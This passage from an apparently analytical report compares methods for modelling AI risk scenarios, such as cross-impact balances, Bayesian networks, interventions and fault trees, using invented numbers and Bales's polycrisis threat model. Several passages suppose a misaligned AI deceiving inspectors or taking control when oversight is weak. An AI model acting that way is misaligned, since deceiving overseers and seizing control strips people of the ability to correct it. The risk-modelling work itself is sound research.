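Schindler compared several of these methods and tried another, Mitchell and Tydeman's cross-event analysis, on a hypothetical crisis in South Asia. Inconsistent answers remained a problem in that trial.

Koessler and Schuett write that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping determines causal influences, but the use they suggest for it is causal. They propose that a company could test how its decision to release a model would influence everything else, including what its competitors do. Correlation also has no direction, so a matrix of correlations for 10 events would need only 45 entries, not the 90 in a cross-impact matrix.

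The causal reading best fits the question experts answer and how analysts use the results. But under that reading, analysts cannot treat the entries as conditional probabilities and expect a meaningful joint distribution. There is also little evidence about whether the method works. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of its accuracy, and Gordon calls it unproved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones. *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling* (1977) treats cross-impact games more modestly, as a "pre-analytical" source of insights for a fuller analysis later.

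### Replacing probabilities with scores

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balances (CIB) in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) mentions the criticism that earlier methods based complicated calculations on expert judgements that could not support them. In CIB, which does not use probabilities, experts judge how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3.

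The analyst then takes one combination of states and adds up the scores that each state receives from the others in the combination. The scores for the alternative states are added up in the same way. If some variable has an alternative with a higher total, the rest of the combination pushes that variable to change. A combination in which this happens to no variable is self-consistent. In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of variable i in the combination, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score for the influence of state k of variable i on state l of variable j. The combination is self-consistent if

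Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every variable j and every state l that it could have. Ties are allowed.

Weimer-Jehle demonstrates the method on five acquaintances who can agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of opinions, but given who influences whom, only two are self-consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both cases even though neither influences the other directly. Helen and Max influence both of them, and this indirect effect would be hard to notice by looking at the pairs one by one.

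The next table applies the method to three variables from the invented story, with scores made up for illustration. It shows how strongly each state on the left supports high pressure, weak oversight and wide deployment. The opposite states (low pressure, strong oversight and limited deployment) receive the same scores with the sign reversed. This convention loses no information because only the differences between scores matter.

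| Illustrative scores | For high pressure | For weak oversight | For wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | – | +2 | +3 |
| Low pressure | – | −2 | −1 |
| Weak oversight | 0 | – | +1 |
| Strong oversight | 0 | – | −1 |
| Wide deployment | +2 | 0 | – |
| Limited deployment | −1 | 0 | – |

The scores include a loop that was missing from the illustrative probabilities. Pressure leads to wide deployment, and wide deployment adds to the pressure, because rivals see a competitor winning customers. In the scores, high pressure also widens deployment more than low pressure limits it, since a company without close rivals still wants to sell its product.

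Consider high pressure, weak oversight and limited deployment. Wide deployment receives +3 from high pressure and +1 from weak oversight, for a total of +4, so limited deployment has −4 and the company will tend to deploy more widely. High pressure receives −1 from limited deployment, so pressure will tend to fall. Two of the three variables therefore have a reason to change. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives these results:

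| Pressure | Oversight | Deployment | Total for high pressure | Total for weak oversight | Total for wide deployment | Variables pushed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | weak | wide | +2 | +2 | +4 | none |
| high | weak | limited | −1 | +2 | +4 | pressure, deployment |
| high | strong | wide | +2 | +2 | +2 | oversight |
| high | strong | limited | −1 | +2 | +2 | all three |
| low | weak | wide | +2 | −2 | 0 | pressure, oversight |
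| low | weak | limited | −1 | −2 | 0 | oversight |
| low | strong | wide | +2 | −2 | −2 | pressure, deployment |
| low | strong | limited | −1 | −2 | −2 | none |

In two combinations, the states of the three variables support one another. One is a race, with high pressure, weak oversight and wide deployment. The other is a cautious world, with low pressure, strong oversight and limited deployment. The original story is an example of the race, which might be hard to escape because, under these scores, if any one variable changes, the other two push it back.

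### What self-consistency shows

Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, describes a self-consistent scenario as a "self-stabilizing trend network". He lists as one of the method's limitations that it studies mental models of reality rather than reality itself. If the experts are wrong about the influences, they will get scenarios that are consistent with their mistakes.

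In the example, the cautious world depends on a single score. Limited deployment lowers pressure by 1, on the assumption that rivals relax when nobody is winning customers. But companies that can't deploy widely might compete just as hard in the laboratory. If limited deployment raised pressure by 1 instead, pressure would always tend to be high and the race would be the only self-consistent combination. An analyst should vary the scores before drawing conclusions from the list of scenarios. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses CIB with panels of AI-simulated experts. Repeating a panel many times could show how often the cautious world stays self-consistent as the scores vary, but not whether the scores are right.

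The same score also affects the results of policy tests. Suppose a licensing rule keeps deployment limited whatever the companies want. With the original scores, pressure then falls and oversight becomes strong, so the rule leads to the cautious world. With the changed score, pressure stays high and oversight stays weak inside the laboratory. If a government instead guarantees strong oversight, the original scores allow both the cautious world and a race with wide deployment, because oversight has only a small effect on deployment. Such comparisons are useful even when nobody believes the exact numbers, because they show which influence the policy's success depends on.

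A combination that fails the test can still occur. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, the race has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 and the cautious world 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224, for a total of 0.56. The six combinations that CIB rejects account for the other 0.44. These probabilities leave out the effect of deployment on pressure, so they aren't fully comparable with the CIB scores, but they show how much an analyst might miss by looking only at the self-consistent scenarios.

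*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to cross-impact methods without probabilities on similar grounds. Risk assessors usually want estimates that may be too high but never too low, and a method that discards combinations without knowing their probabilities can't guarantee this. The objection is right about risk estimates, but it has less force against the use Weimer-Jehle mainly recommends for CIB, which is exploring how a situation might develop when people understand the influences only qualitatively.

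Counting how many starting combinations lead to each scenario in CIB does not give reliable probabilities, because the result can depend on the rule for updating the variables. The counts would come from a procedure called succession, which starts from any combination, moves the variables to the states with the highest totals and repeats this until nothing changes. From a starting point of high pressure, strong oversight and limited deployment, the usual rule changes all three variables at once, and after two more steps the sequence ends in the race. Under another rule that Weimer-Jehle describes, only one variable changes at a time, starting with the one that reacts fastest. If that is pressure, it falls immediately and the sequence ends in the cautious world.

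All the rules lead to the same self-consistent combinations, but the number of starting points that lead to each one varies by rule. Under the usual rule, with tied variables staying as they are, six of the eight starting combinations end in the race. If pressure reacts fastest, four do. These counts depend on the rule as much as on the world, so neither 6/8 nor 4/8 is the probability of the race.

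Some loops never settle into a self-consistent scenario. In the invented story, a warning incident makes strong oversight more likely, strong oversight prevents further incidents, a quiet period lets oversight weaken, and weak oversight leads to another incident. If these are the only two variables and the only influences, none of the four combinations is self-consistent. Succession cycles through them, which Weimer-Jehle calls a cyclic attractor. An analyst who looked only for self-consistent scenarios would miss this cycle, although it is a reasonable account of how regulation can lag behind accidents.

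Searching for stable combinations suits some long-term questions. For example, the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* presents the method as a way to find possible stable futures for interacting global systems. But a catastrophe can happen before anything becomes stable. The usual rule goes from high pressure, strong oversight and limited deployment to the race by passing through a combination with low pressure, weak oversight and wide deployment. A misaligned system could take control at that point, leaving people no chance to move to the next step.

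*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) extends CIB to situations that have not settled. It adds random shocks to the matrix and to the totals during succession, and considers extreme and unexpected outcomes. The paper describes the result, when used honestly, as "structured expert judgement stepped through time". The steps still have no natural length, so three steps could represent three months or thirty years unless the analyst gives each one a date.

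CIB also assumes that influences add up. Weak oversight contributes +1 to wide deployment regardless of the level of pressure or the state of any other variable. This may be wrong for the most important part of the story. If misalignment were a fourth variable, strong oversight might limit deployment when inspectors can recognise a misaligned system but have no effect when the system deceives them, and no single score would cover both cases. Weimer-Jehle handles influences that depend on context by using a separate matrix for each context. This works well for one such dependency, but three two-state conditions would require eight matrices.

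## Bayesian networks and what makes their arrows causal

Cross-impact balances cannot easily represent an influence whose strength depends on something else. A Bayesian network can, because it gives each variable a separate probability for every combination of its causes' values. These probabilities also define one joint distribution, so an analyst can calculate the probability of the catastrophe without contradictions like those in Gordon's matrix.

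### A graph and its tables

A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The graph must be acyclic, which means that no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. The variable's conditional probability table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states.

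In the invented story, competitive pressure has arrows to oversight and deployment, and misalignment, oversight and deployment each have an arrow to catastrophe. This network leaves out the warning incident for now. The numbers below replace the earlier ones and give competitive pressure a stronger effect. Both sets are made up for illustration.

| Variable and state | Parents | Illustrative probability |
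|---|---|---|
| Pressure high | none | 0.5 |
| Misalignment present | none | 0.2 |
| Oversight weak | pressure | 0.8 if pressure is high, 0.1 if low |
| Deployment wide | pressure | 0.9 if pressure is high, 0.2 if low |
| Catastrophe | misalignment, oversight, deployment | 0.3 if misalignment, weak oversight and wide deployment coincide, otherwise 0 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, gives the rule that connects the graph to the joint distribution. The probability of any full combination of states is the product of one entry from each table:

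P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the states of variable i's parents. This is the factorisation of the joint distribution. For the story, it becomes

P(pressure) × P(misalignment) × P(oversight | pressure) × P(deployment | pressure) × P(catastrophe | misalignment, oversight, deployment)

The five tables need 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 14 probabilities, whereas an unrestricted joint distribution of five two-state variables needs 31. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing. For instance, there is no arrow between oversight and deployment, so the two are independent at any given level of pressure.

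Catastrophe requires both weak oversight and wide deployment. The probability of high pressure, weak oversight and wide deployment occurring together is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. With low pressure instead, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, for a total of 0.37. Multiplying by 0.2 for misalignment and by 0.3 for the last step gives an illustrative probability of catastrophe of 0.0222, or 2.22 per cent. Almost all of it comes from cases with high pressure.

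An analyst who knew only the overall probability of each failure would understate the risk by a third. Weak oversight has an overall probability of 0.45 and wide deployment 0.55. Treating them as independent ignores their shared cause and gives 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.3, or 1.49 per cent.

### Seeing wide deployment and ordering it

With the same illustrative numbers, if an observer learns that deployment is wide, the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.0222 / 0.55, or 4.0 per cent. If a government instead makes deployment wide by decree, whatever the competitive pressure, the probability is only 2.7 per cent.

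The two results differ because wide deployment is evidence of high pressure when it is observed, but not when it is decreed. When deployment is wide, the probability of catastrophe is 4.8 per cent under high pressure and 0.6 per cent under low pressure. Observing wide deployment raises the probability of high pressure from 0.5 to 0.82, and averaging 4.8 and 0.6 with those weights gives 4.0 per cent. A decree gives no evidence about the rivals, so the probability of high pressure stays at 0.5 and the average is 2.7 per cent.

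Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, writes an intervention as do(X = x) and represents it by a kind of surgery on the graph. The analyst deletes every arrow into the variable that somebody sets from outside, removes its table from the product and leaves the other tables alone. Under the decree, the product becomes

P(pressure) × P(misalignment) × P(oversight | pressure) × P(catastrophe | misalignment, oversight, wide)

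Oversight is still weak with probability 0.45, so catastrophe has probability 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.027. The same result follows from what Pearl calls the adjustment formula, which averages over the parents of the variable in question, using their original probabilities:

P(catastrophe | do(wide)) = Σ P(catastrophe | wide, pressure) × P(pressure)

Pearl's example is a garden sprinkler that somebody uses mainly in dry seasons. Finding it on is evidence of a dry season, but turning it on yourself is not. The decree adds about half a percentage point to the original 2.2 per cent. An official who confused observing with intervening, and took 4.0 per cent as the result of the decree, would think it added 1.8 points, nearly four times as much.

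### One distribution, two sets of advice

A network can match every observed frequency and still have its arrows pointing the wrong way. Pearl points out that, with suitable probability tables, an arrow from smoke to fire and an arrow from fire to smoke represent the joint distribution of the two equally well. Only the arrow from fire to smoke is causal, because putting out the fire stops the smoke but clearing the smoke doesn't put out the fire.

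An analyst could also reverse the arrow from pressure to deployment in the story, reasoning that companies compete harder once products are everywhere. Deployment would then have no parents and be wide with probability 0.55. Pressure would be high with probability 0.82 if deployment is wide and 0.11 if it is limited. If the other tables stayed the same, every combination of states would have the same probability as before, so the analyst could not use any record of what companies did to distinguish the two networks.

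They give opposite advice, however. Compare a treaty that keeps pressure low with a licensing rule that leaves only a 6 per cent chance of wide deployment:

| Probability of catastrophe (illustrative) | Pressure affects deployment | Deployment affects pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.12% | 0.33% |
| Licensing rule | 0.16% | 0.24% |

If pressure affects deployment, the treaty makes wide deployment less likely and also strengthens oversight, so it is the better policy. In the reversed network, the treaty leaves the probability of wide deployment at 0.55, and the licensing rule looks better. A government that relied on the wrong network would choose the worse policy even with perfect data and arithmetic.

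Data can rule out some arrows. Pearl cites a 1990 theorem, which he published with Thomas Verma, that two graphs fit the same distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet. Reversing both arrows that leave pressure would create a new v-structure, because the arrows from oversight and deployment would then meet at pressure. That graph makes oversight and deployment independent overall, so weak oversight and wide deployment would coincide in about 25 per cent of cases. An observed figure of 37 per cent would be strong evidence against that graph. But *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that, in a precise sense, observational data almost always leave the effects of interventions undetermined.

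### What a causal reading assumes

The extra information has to come from assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal methods need assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Pearl (2009) makes the stronger claim in *Causal inference in statistics* that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observation alone cannot test.

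Most of these assumptions are in the arrows the analyst leaves out. Leaving out an arrow rules out any direct influence, whereas drawing one only allows for an influence, which its table may show to be weak. The story's network has no arrow from pressure to misalignment. A critic could well dispute this, since a company in a hurry may also train its systems carelessly. Suppose misalignment had a probability of 0.3 under high pressure and 0.1 under low pressure. Its overall probability would still be 0.2, but the probability of catastrophe would rise from 2.2 to 3.3 per cent.

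A causal reading also requires that the network leave out no common cause. An analyst who overlooked competitive pressure, which causes both weak oversight and wide deployment, would find wide deployment in 82 per cent of cases with weak oversight and 33 per cent with strong oversight. The analyst would naturally conclude that inspectors restrain deployment. In the original network inspectors have no effect on deployment, so hiring more of them would leave the probability of wide deployment at 55 per cent.

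An unmeasured common cause is less of a problem if the analyst knows about it, because Pearl's back-door criterion identifies other variables to adjust for instead. Here, deployment is linked to catastrophe directly and by a back route through pressure and oversight. Adjusting for oversight blocks the back route, and deployment doesn't affect oversight, so the analyst can average over oversight instead of pressure. With wide deployment, the probability of catastrophe is 6 per cent if oversight is weak and zero if it is strong. Oversight is weak with probability 0.45, so the average is again 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 per cent.

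Experts may also notice a missing cause while they are filling in the tables. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes building a network of about 30 variables with a plant pathologist to diagnose root damage in apple trees. In the draft, weather records influenced both cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region. The pathologist then realised that the damage and the reports were related even when the weather records were known, because both depended on whether there really was cold damage in the region. Adding actual regional cold damage as a variable solved the problem. In the AI story, an expert who expects oversight and deployment to be related even at a fixed level of pressure should look for a missing common cause, such as a government that wants to win a technological race.

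Finally, the mechanisms must stay the same when somebody intervenes. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* defines a network as causal if each variable has the same probabilities given its parents whether people set the parents' states or merely observe them. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) adds that the intervention must have no "side effects" that the model leaves out. A decree to deploy AI widely could easily have such side effects. If the government also hired inspectors and thereby cut the probability of weak oversight to 0.3, the probability of catastrophe under the decree would be 1.8 per cent, lower than with no decree. The assumption that mechanisms stay the same is probably the hardest to defend for AI, because a law strict enough to matter would change how companies behave in several ways.

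### Large tables and the noisy-OR

A variable with n two-state parents needs a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of their states, so three parents require 8 and ten require 1,024. Variables with more states require even more. In Henrion's network, one symptom with four levels and three possible causes would have needed 54 numbers, more than any expert can estimate carefully for a single symptom.

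The usual economy is the noisy-OR, which Pearl introduced in the 1980s. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone, with some probability pᵢ, and that whether it succeeds doesn't depend on which other causes are present. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails:

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where the product covers the causes that are present. The expert now gives n numbers instead of 2ⁿ. Henrion recommends adding a base rate p₀ for causes that nobody has listed. If the expert's figure for each cause already includes that base rate, the formula becomes

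P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π[(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₀)]

Henrion could check the formula against the pathologist's direct answers. The pathologist had put the probability of late-season growth at 0.1 with no listed cause, 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. The formula gives 0.91 for the fourth figure, based on the first three. With late fertilisation as another possible cause, the formula would have needed four numbers instead of eight, with almost no loss of accuracy. For the symptom with 54 entries, an extended version of the formula needed only 10 numbers and again came close to the pathologist's judgements.

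The method suits apple trees because each of these causes can act alone. It doesn't suit the catastrophe in the story, which needs three conditions at once. An expert would correctly say that none of them alone could cause it, so the noisy-OR would have pᵢ = 0 for each and make the catastrophe impossible. An analyst could instead choose the pᵢ so that all three together give the right figure of 0.3. Each would have to be about 0.11, so even the wide deployment of a safe system under strong oversight would have an 11 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall probability would be 12.7 per cent instead of 2.2. A noisy-AND gate, which *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) describes alongside the noisy-OR, would be a better choice because it is meant for causes that must coincide.

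The noisy-OR also fails when causes cancel out. In a noisy-OR, each additional cause can only raise the probability of the effect, but a warning incident may strengthen oversight while competition weakens it. *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering* (Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker, 2015) reports that careless use of the noisy-OR can substantially reduce a network's performance, especially in fields with such cancellation, and offers a replacement for those cases. But the noisy-OR can be good enough even when its assumptions are false. *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* (Woudenberg and van der Gaag, 2015) shows how its errors spread through a network and identifies conditions under which they do little harm.

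*Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* proposes another way to reduce the number of probabilities experts must give, intended for defence networks, where a variable's parents rarely act independently. Experts weight the parents by relative influence and give probabilities only for a limited set of combinations in which the parents' states naturally go together. An algorithm fills in the rest, and the experts' work again grows in proportion to the number of parents. It is probably worth asking experts about all eight rows of the catastrophe table, though, because that table is so important.

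### Updating on a warning incident

The warning incident can now be added to the network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident has a probability of 0.4 if the system is misaligned and 0.05 if it isn't. The overall probability of an incident is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. After an incident, the probability of misalignment is 0.08 / 0.12, or 0.67, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.67 × 0.37 × 0.3, or 7.4 per cent. If no incident occurs, the probability of catastrophe falls to 1.5 per cent.

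If investigators then find that an ordinary software fault was enough to cause the incident, the probability of misalignment drops back to 0.2. This is called "explaining away", and it happens because two independent causes become related once we observe their common effect.

So far the incident is only evidence. In the story, a visible failure might also have changed the outcome, which requires an arrow from the incident to oversight. Suppose an incident halves the probability of weak oversight at each level of pressure. The probability of catastrophe after an incident is then 3.7 per cent, half of what it would be without the response. But it is still twice the 1.8 per cent that the extended network gives before anyone knows whether an incident will happen. Someone who compared only these two figures might conclude that the response had made things worse.

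The result is quite different if a regulator stages a demonstration that alarms people as much as a real incident would. The demonstration is not evidence that this company's system is misaligned, so the probability of misalignment stays at 0.2. If oversight improves as much as it would after a real incident, the probability of catastrophe is 1.1 per cent.

This distinction affects how to read experts' forecasts. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a thesis on modelling AI risk, reports a 2024 study by McCaslin and colleagues in which experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 17 per cent. Their figure was 31.6 per cent if a certain kind of AI warning incident happened by 2030 and 14.3 per cent if it didn't. The experts evidently thought that the danger revealed by such an incident would outweigh any improvement in the response to it. Their answers don't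 imply that preventing or concealing incidents would make extinction less likely.

Updates like these can depend heavily on small probabilities. If a safe system had a 1 per cent chance of an incident instead of 5 per cent, the probability of misalignment after an incident would be 0.91. With a 10 per cent chance, it would be 0.50. Henrion found the same sensitivity when estimating cold damage to apple trees. The weather made damage in the region almost certain, but there were no reports of any. Raising the probability that damage would go unreported from 0.025 to 0.1 would have doubled the final probability of damage, from 0.33 to 0.67. According to Henrion's analysis, errors in a chain of causes tend to shrink on their way to the outcome, while errors in interpreting surprising evidence can grow.

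### Feedback in time slices

Weak oversight makes incidents more likely, so adding an arrow from the incident back to oversight would create a loop, which a Bayesian network does not allow. The standard solution is to give each variable a date. Oversight in 2027 affects incidents in 2027, which affect oversight in 2028, and there is no loop because no arrow points backwards in time. The same solution works for pressure and deployment, which can also influence each other.

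A network of this kind is a dynamic Bayesian network. *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks* (2016) defines it by two sorts of arrows. Some join variables within a time slice, and others, labelled "+1", lead from one slice to the next. Only the arrows within a slice have to be acyclic. *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) explains that biologists use such networks to model genes that regulate one another. *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) gives another example, the loop in which glucose triggers the release of insulin and insulin lowers glucose. An analyst can follow such a loop whether or not it settles down, which is an advantage over looking only for self-consistent combinations.

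Many variables also tend to stay as they are. *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) presented an early network that included this tendency. A network for the story would represent it with an arrow from oversight in one year to oversight in the next, and with a table in which catastrophe is permanent once it has happened.

Analysts usually keep the work manageable by using the same tables for every slice. That is reasonable for glucose but doubtful for AI, because a system released in 2030 may be much harder to oversee than one released in 2027. Also, if each slice covers a year, the model as drawn cannot represent regulators responding to an incident within weeks.

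### Fault trees and event trees

Before Bayesian networks became common, safety engineers had fault trees and event trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* treats fault tree analysis as a deductive method. The analyst starts with an accident and works back to its causes, joining them with AND gates where all must occur and OR gates where one is enough. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Touzet and colleagues explain that analysts often combine the two, using fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard in the event tree is to fail. A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one critical event. In Touzet and colleagues' example, that event is the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. The diagram shows causes and preventive barriers on the left, and consequences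 and emergency measures on the right.

In a fault tree for the story, an AND gate would combine misalignment, weak oversight, wide deployment and a fourth event, of probability 0.3, that stands for the last step. A basic fault tree treats these events as independent, which gives the mistaken 1.49 per cent. An event tree can reach the correct 2.22 per cent, because the analyst can enter 0.82, the probability of wide deployment given weak oversight, on the relevant branch. But the tree doesn't show that the 0.82 comes from competitive pressure. Someone who used it to test the effect of stricter oversight might wrongly expect deployment to fall too.

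In *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks*, Bobbio shows that any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network that gives the same results. An engineer can then add dependencies between components and use the network to reason back from a failure to its likely causes. Fault trees are still easier to draw and check, and when failures are independent, a network adds little to the calculation.

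## Combining the three tools on a story with feedback

De Waal and Ritchey treat morphological analysis and Bayesian networks as two phases of one modelling process, and a cross-impact matrix fits between them. The polycrisis account mentioned earlier is a good test of the full sequence because it is written in prose and contains a feedback loop.

### Bales's account

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. These harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

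Most of the causal content is in the claim that the harms interact. Bales mainly argues that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated attacks and accidents can use up money, staff and public patience, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection and so have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. A society weakened in these ways might let power become extremely concentrated, hand most decisions to AI systems, or fail to stop an AI takeover that it could otherwise have resisted.

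Bales wants to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate. The account also starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and nobody builds AI agents with unlimited ambitions. A probability calculated from it would therefore apply only to futures that start that way, which people could easily forget when quoting the number.

### From sentences to a field

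In a footnote, Bales describes a loop in which disinformation undermines the way society functions, which might raise unemployment. Higher unemployment might increase alienation, which might make people more susceptible to disinformation, "and so on". The modeller starts by marking the four causal claims. Nadkarni and Shenoy build maps of experts' beliefs from texts in a similar way in *A Bayesian network approach to making inferences in causal maps*. Software can now do some of the marking.

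The fourth claim doesn't quite close the loop. If people become more susceptible, disinformation does more damage, but the amount of it doesn't necessarily increase. The simplest fix is to merge susceptibility and the amount of disinformation into one variable, how widely people believe false claims, though the modeller has invented that variable. The word "might" could also mean that an influence is weak, that it may not exist, or that it exists only in some countries, and an arrow doesn't show which.

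Next, each variable needs states that an observer could recognise. The thresholds below are invented for illustration.

| Variable | Bad state | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | widespread | Over 30% of adults accept most of ten false claims in a yearly survey |
| Response capacity | weak | Emergency services miss over half of their yearly targets |
| Unemployment | high | Over 10% of the workforce |
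| Alienation | high | Over half of adults tell pollsters that the political system ignores them |

Thresholds let two people agree on whether unemployment is high, but 11 per cent and 40 per cent then count as the same state. The variables in the Cascade Institute's polycrisis model are much broader, and each one is a whole global system. The model therefore covers more of the world, but it is harder to say which state a variable is in.

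Four variables with two values each have 16 combinations, and the loop describes the one in which everything is bad. The other 15 are all possible. Strong capacity with high alienation could describe either a well-run country whose citizens distrust it or a police state. Bales mentions in another footnote that weak states might suffer authoritarian coups that make them strong again. Capacity therefore needs a third value, "strong but repressive", which raises the number of combinations to 24. The calculations below keep two values for simplicity.

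The morphological field also helps a modeller see branches that the story leaves out. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, AI might make governments more capable, and a crisis might make people warier of AI. Bales knowingly sets these possibilities aside to study how things could go badly wrong, which is reasonable for that purpose. But a model with only harmful influences will overstate the danger, so a modeller who wants a probability has to put them back, and the result is then no longer purely a model of Bales's account.

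### From a matrix to a network

A cross-impact matrix for four variables has 12 cells. In a loop, every variable eventually influences every other, so an expert could justify an entry in every cell. To find the direct influences, the modeller imagines holding the intermediate variables fixed. For example, the modeller asks whether higher unemployment would still spread false beliefs if alienation stayed the same. If not, an entry for the effect of unemployment on false beliefs would count the path through alienation twice.

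| Influence of | On false beliefs | On capacity | On unemployment | On alienation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | – | direct | through capacity | through capacity and unemployment |
| Weak capacity | through unemployment and alienation | – | direct | through unemployment |
| Unemployment | through alienation | through alienation | – | direct |
| Alienation | direct | direct | through capacity | – |

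Of the five direct influences that remain, four come from the footnote. The fifth, from alienation to capacity, comes from Bales's discussion of unrest, in which alienated people support attempts to overthrow the elite and the conflict weakens the state. This could happen even if false beliefs stayed the same.

Some of the deleted cells are debatable. Weak capacity might alienate people who still have jobs, such as those waiting years for an operation. A modeller who believes this should add the arrow but record that Bales didn't propose it. In *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks*, Nadkarni and Shenoy likewise modify the structure of an expert's causal map before using it as a network. They demonstrate this on a systems analyst's map of an information technology application.

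The five arrows still form loops, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. Deleting an arrow would easily solve that, but *Structure Learning in Causal Cyclic Networks* (Itani, Ohannessian and colleagues, 2010) points out that a graph without cycles can match the joint distribution of such variables but never their causal structure, so it may predict the effects of interventions wrongly. For example, if the modeller deleted the arrow from alienation to false beliefs, a programme that reduced alienation would appear not to affect false beliefs.

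Time slices avoid this. Suppose false beliefs affect capacity, unemployment and alienation within the same year, while alienation affects false beliefs and capacity the following year. Bales gives no dates, so the one-year delay is another addition to the story.

Finally, the tables need numbers, which Bales doesn't supply. Suppose, for illustration, that for each of the four arrows in the footnote, the bad state has a probability of 0.7 if its cause is in the bad state and 0.2 if it isn't. If false beliefs are widespread this year, the probability is 0.70 that capacity is weak, 0.55 that unemployment is high, 0.475 that alienation is high, and 0.44 that false beliefs are widespread next year. If they aren't widespread this year, the last probability is 0.375. Each cause therefore raises the probability of its direct effect by 50 percentage points, but widespread false beliefs this year raise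 the probability of widespread false beliefs next year by only about 6.

The effect of a full turn of the loop is the product of the four differences, g = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If a permanent flood of AI-generated propaganda raised the probability of widespread false beliefs every year, its long-run effect on alienation would be 1/(1 − g) = 1.07 times its first-year effect. For the loop to double the effect, each link would have to change the probability by 84 percentage points. If we add the fifth arrow and alienation raises the probability of weak capacity by 20 points, g rises to 0.1125 and the multiplier to 1.13.

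Bales writes that loops are most worrying when the intensification fades slowly or not at all. With these numbers, it fades almost immediately. A loop made of several uncertain links is probably weaker than it sounds, but the result is also partly due to each variable having only two states. Once alienation is high, it cannot rise further, so the model cannot represent a spiral that worsens with every turn. Adding more states would help, as would adding arrows that make alienation persist from year to year. For risks with feedback, Chin recommends different techniques, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, and keeps traditional risk management for linear risks.

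Harms can also interact without a feedback loop. For example, weak capacity could worsen both a cyberattack and a disease outbreak in the same month. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 study, turned five catastrophe narratives into projections of 19 indicators up to 2075. The modelled world recovered within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. But when the study assumed a "modest interaction effect" among three to five catastrophes, economic decline alone put humanity on a path towards extinction. A cross-impact matrix could not have supplied this assumption, because it records only effects between pairs.

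### Why pairs do not fix the whole

In the earlier example, three events each have probability 1/2 and are independent in every pair, so any two occur together with probability 1/4. The probability that all three occur, t, can be anything from 0 to 1/4. Any two events occur without the third with probability 1/4 − t, and each event occurs alone with probability 1/2 − 2(1/4 − t) − t = t. None of them occurs with probability 1 − t − 3(1/4 − t) − 3t = 1/4 − t. Every possible outcome therefore has probability t or 1/4 − t, and both are valid probabilities for any t from 0 to 1/4.

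| What occurs | Probability | If t = 0 | If t = 1/8 | If t = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | t | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two particular events only | 1/4 − t | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| One particular event only | t | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| None | 1/4 − t | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |

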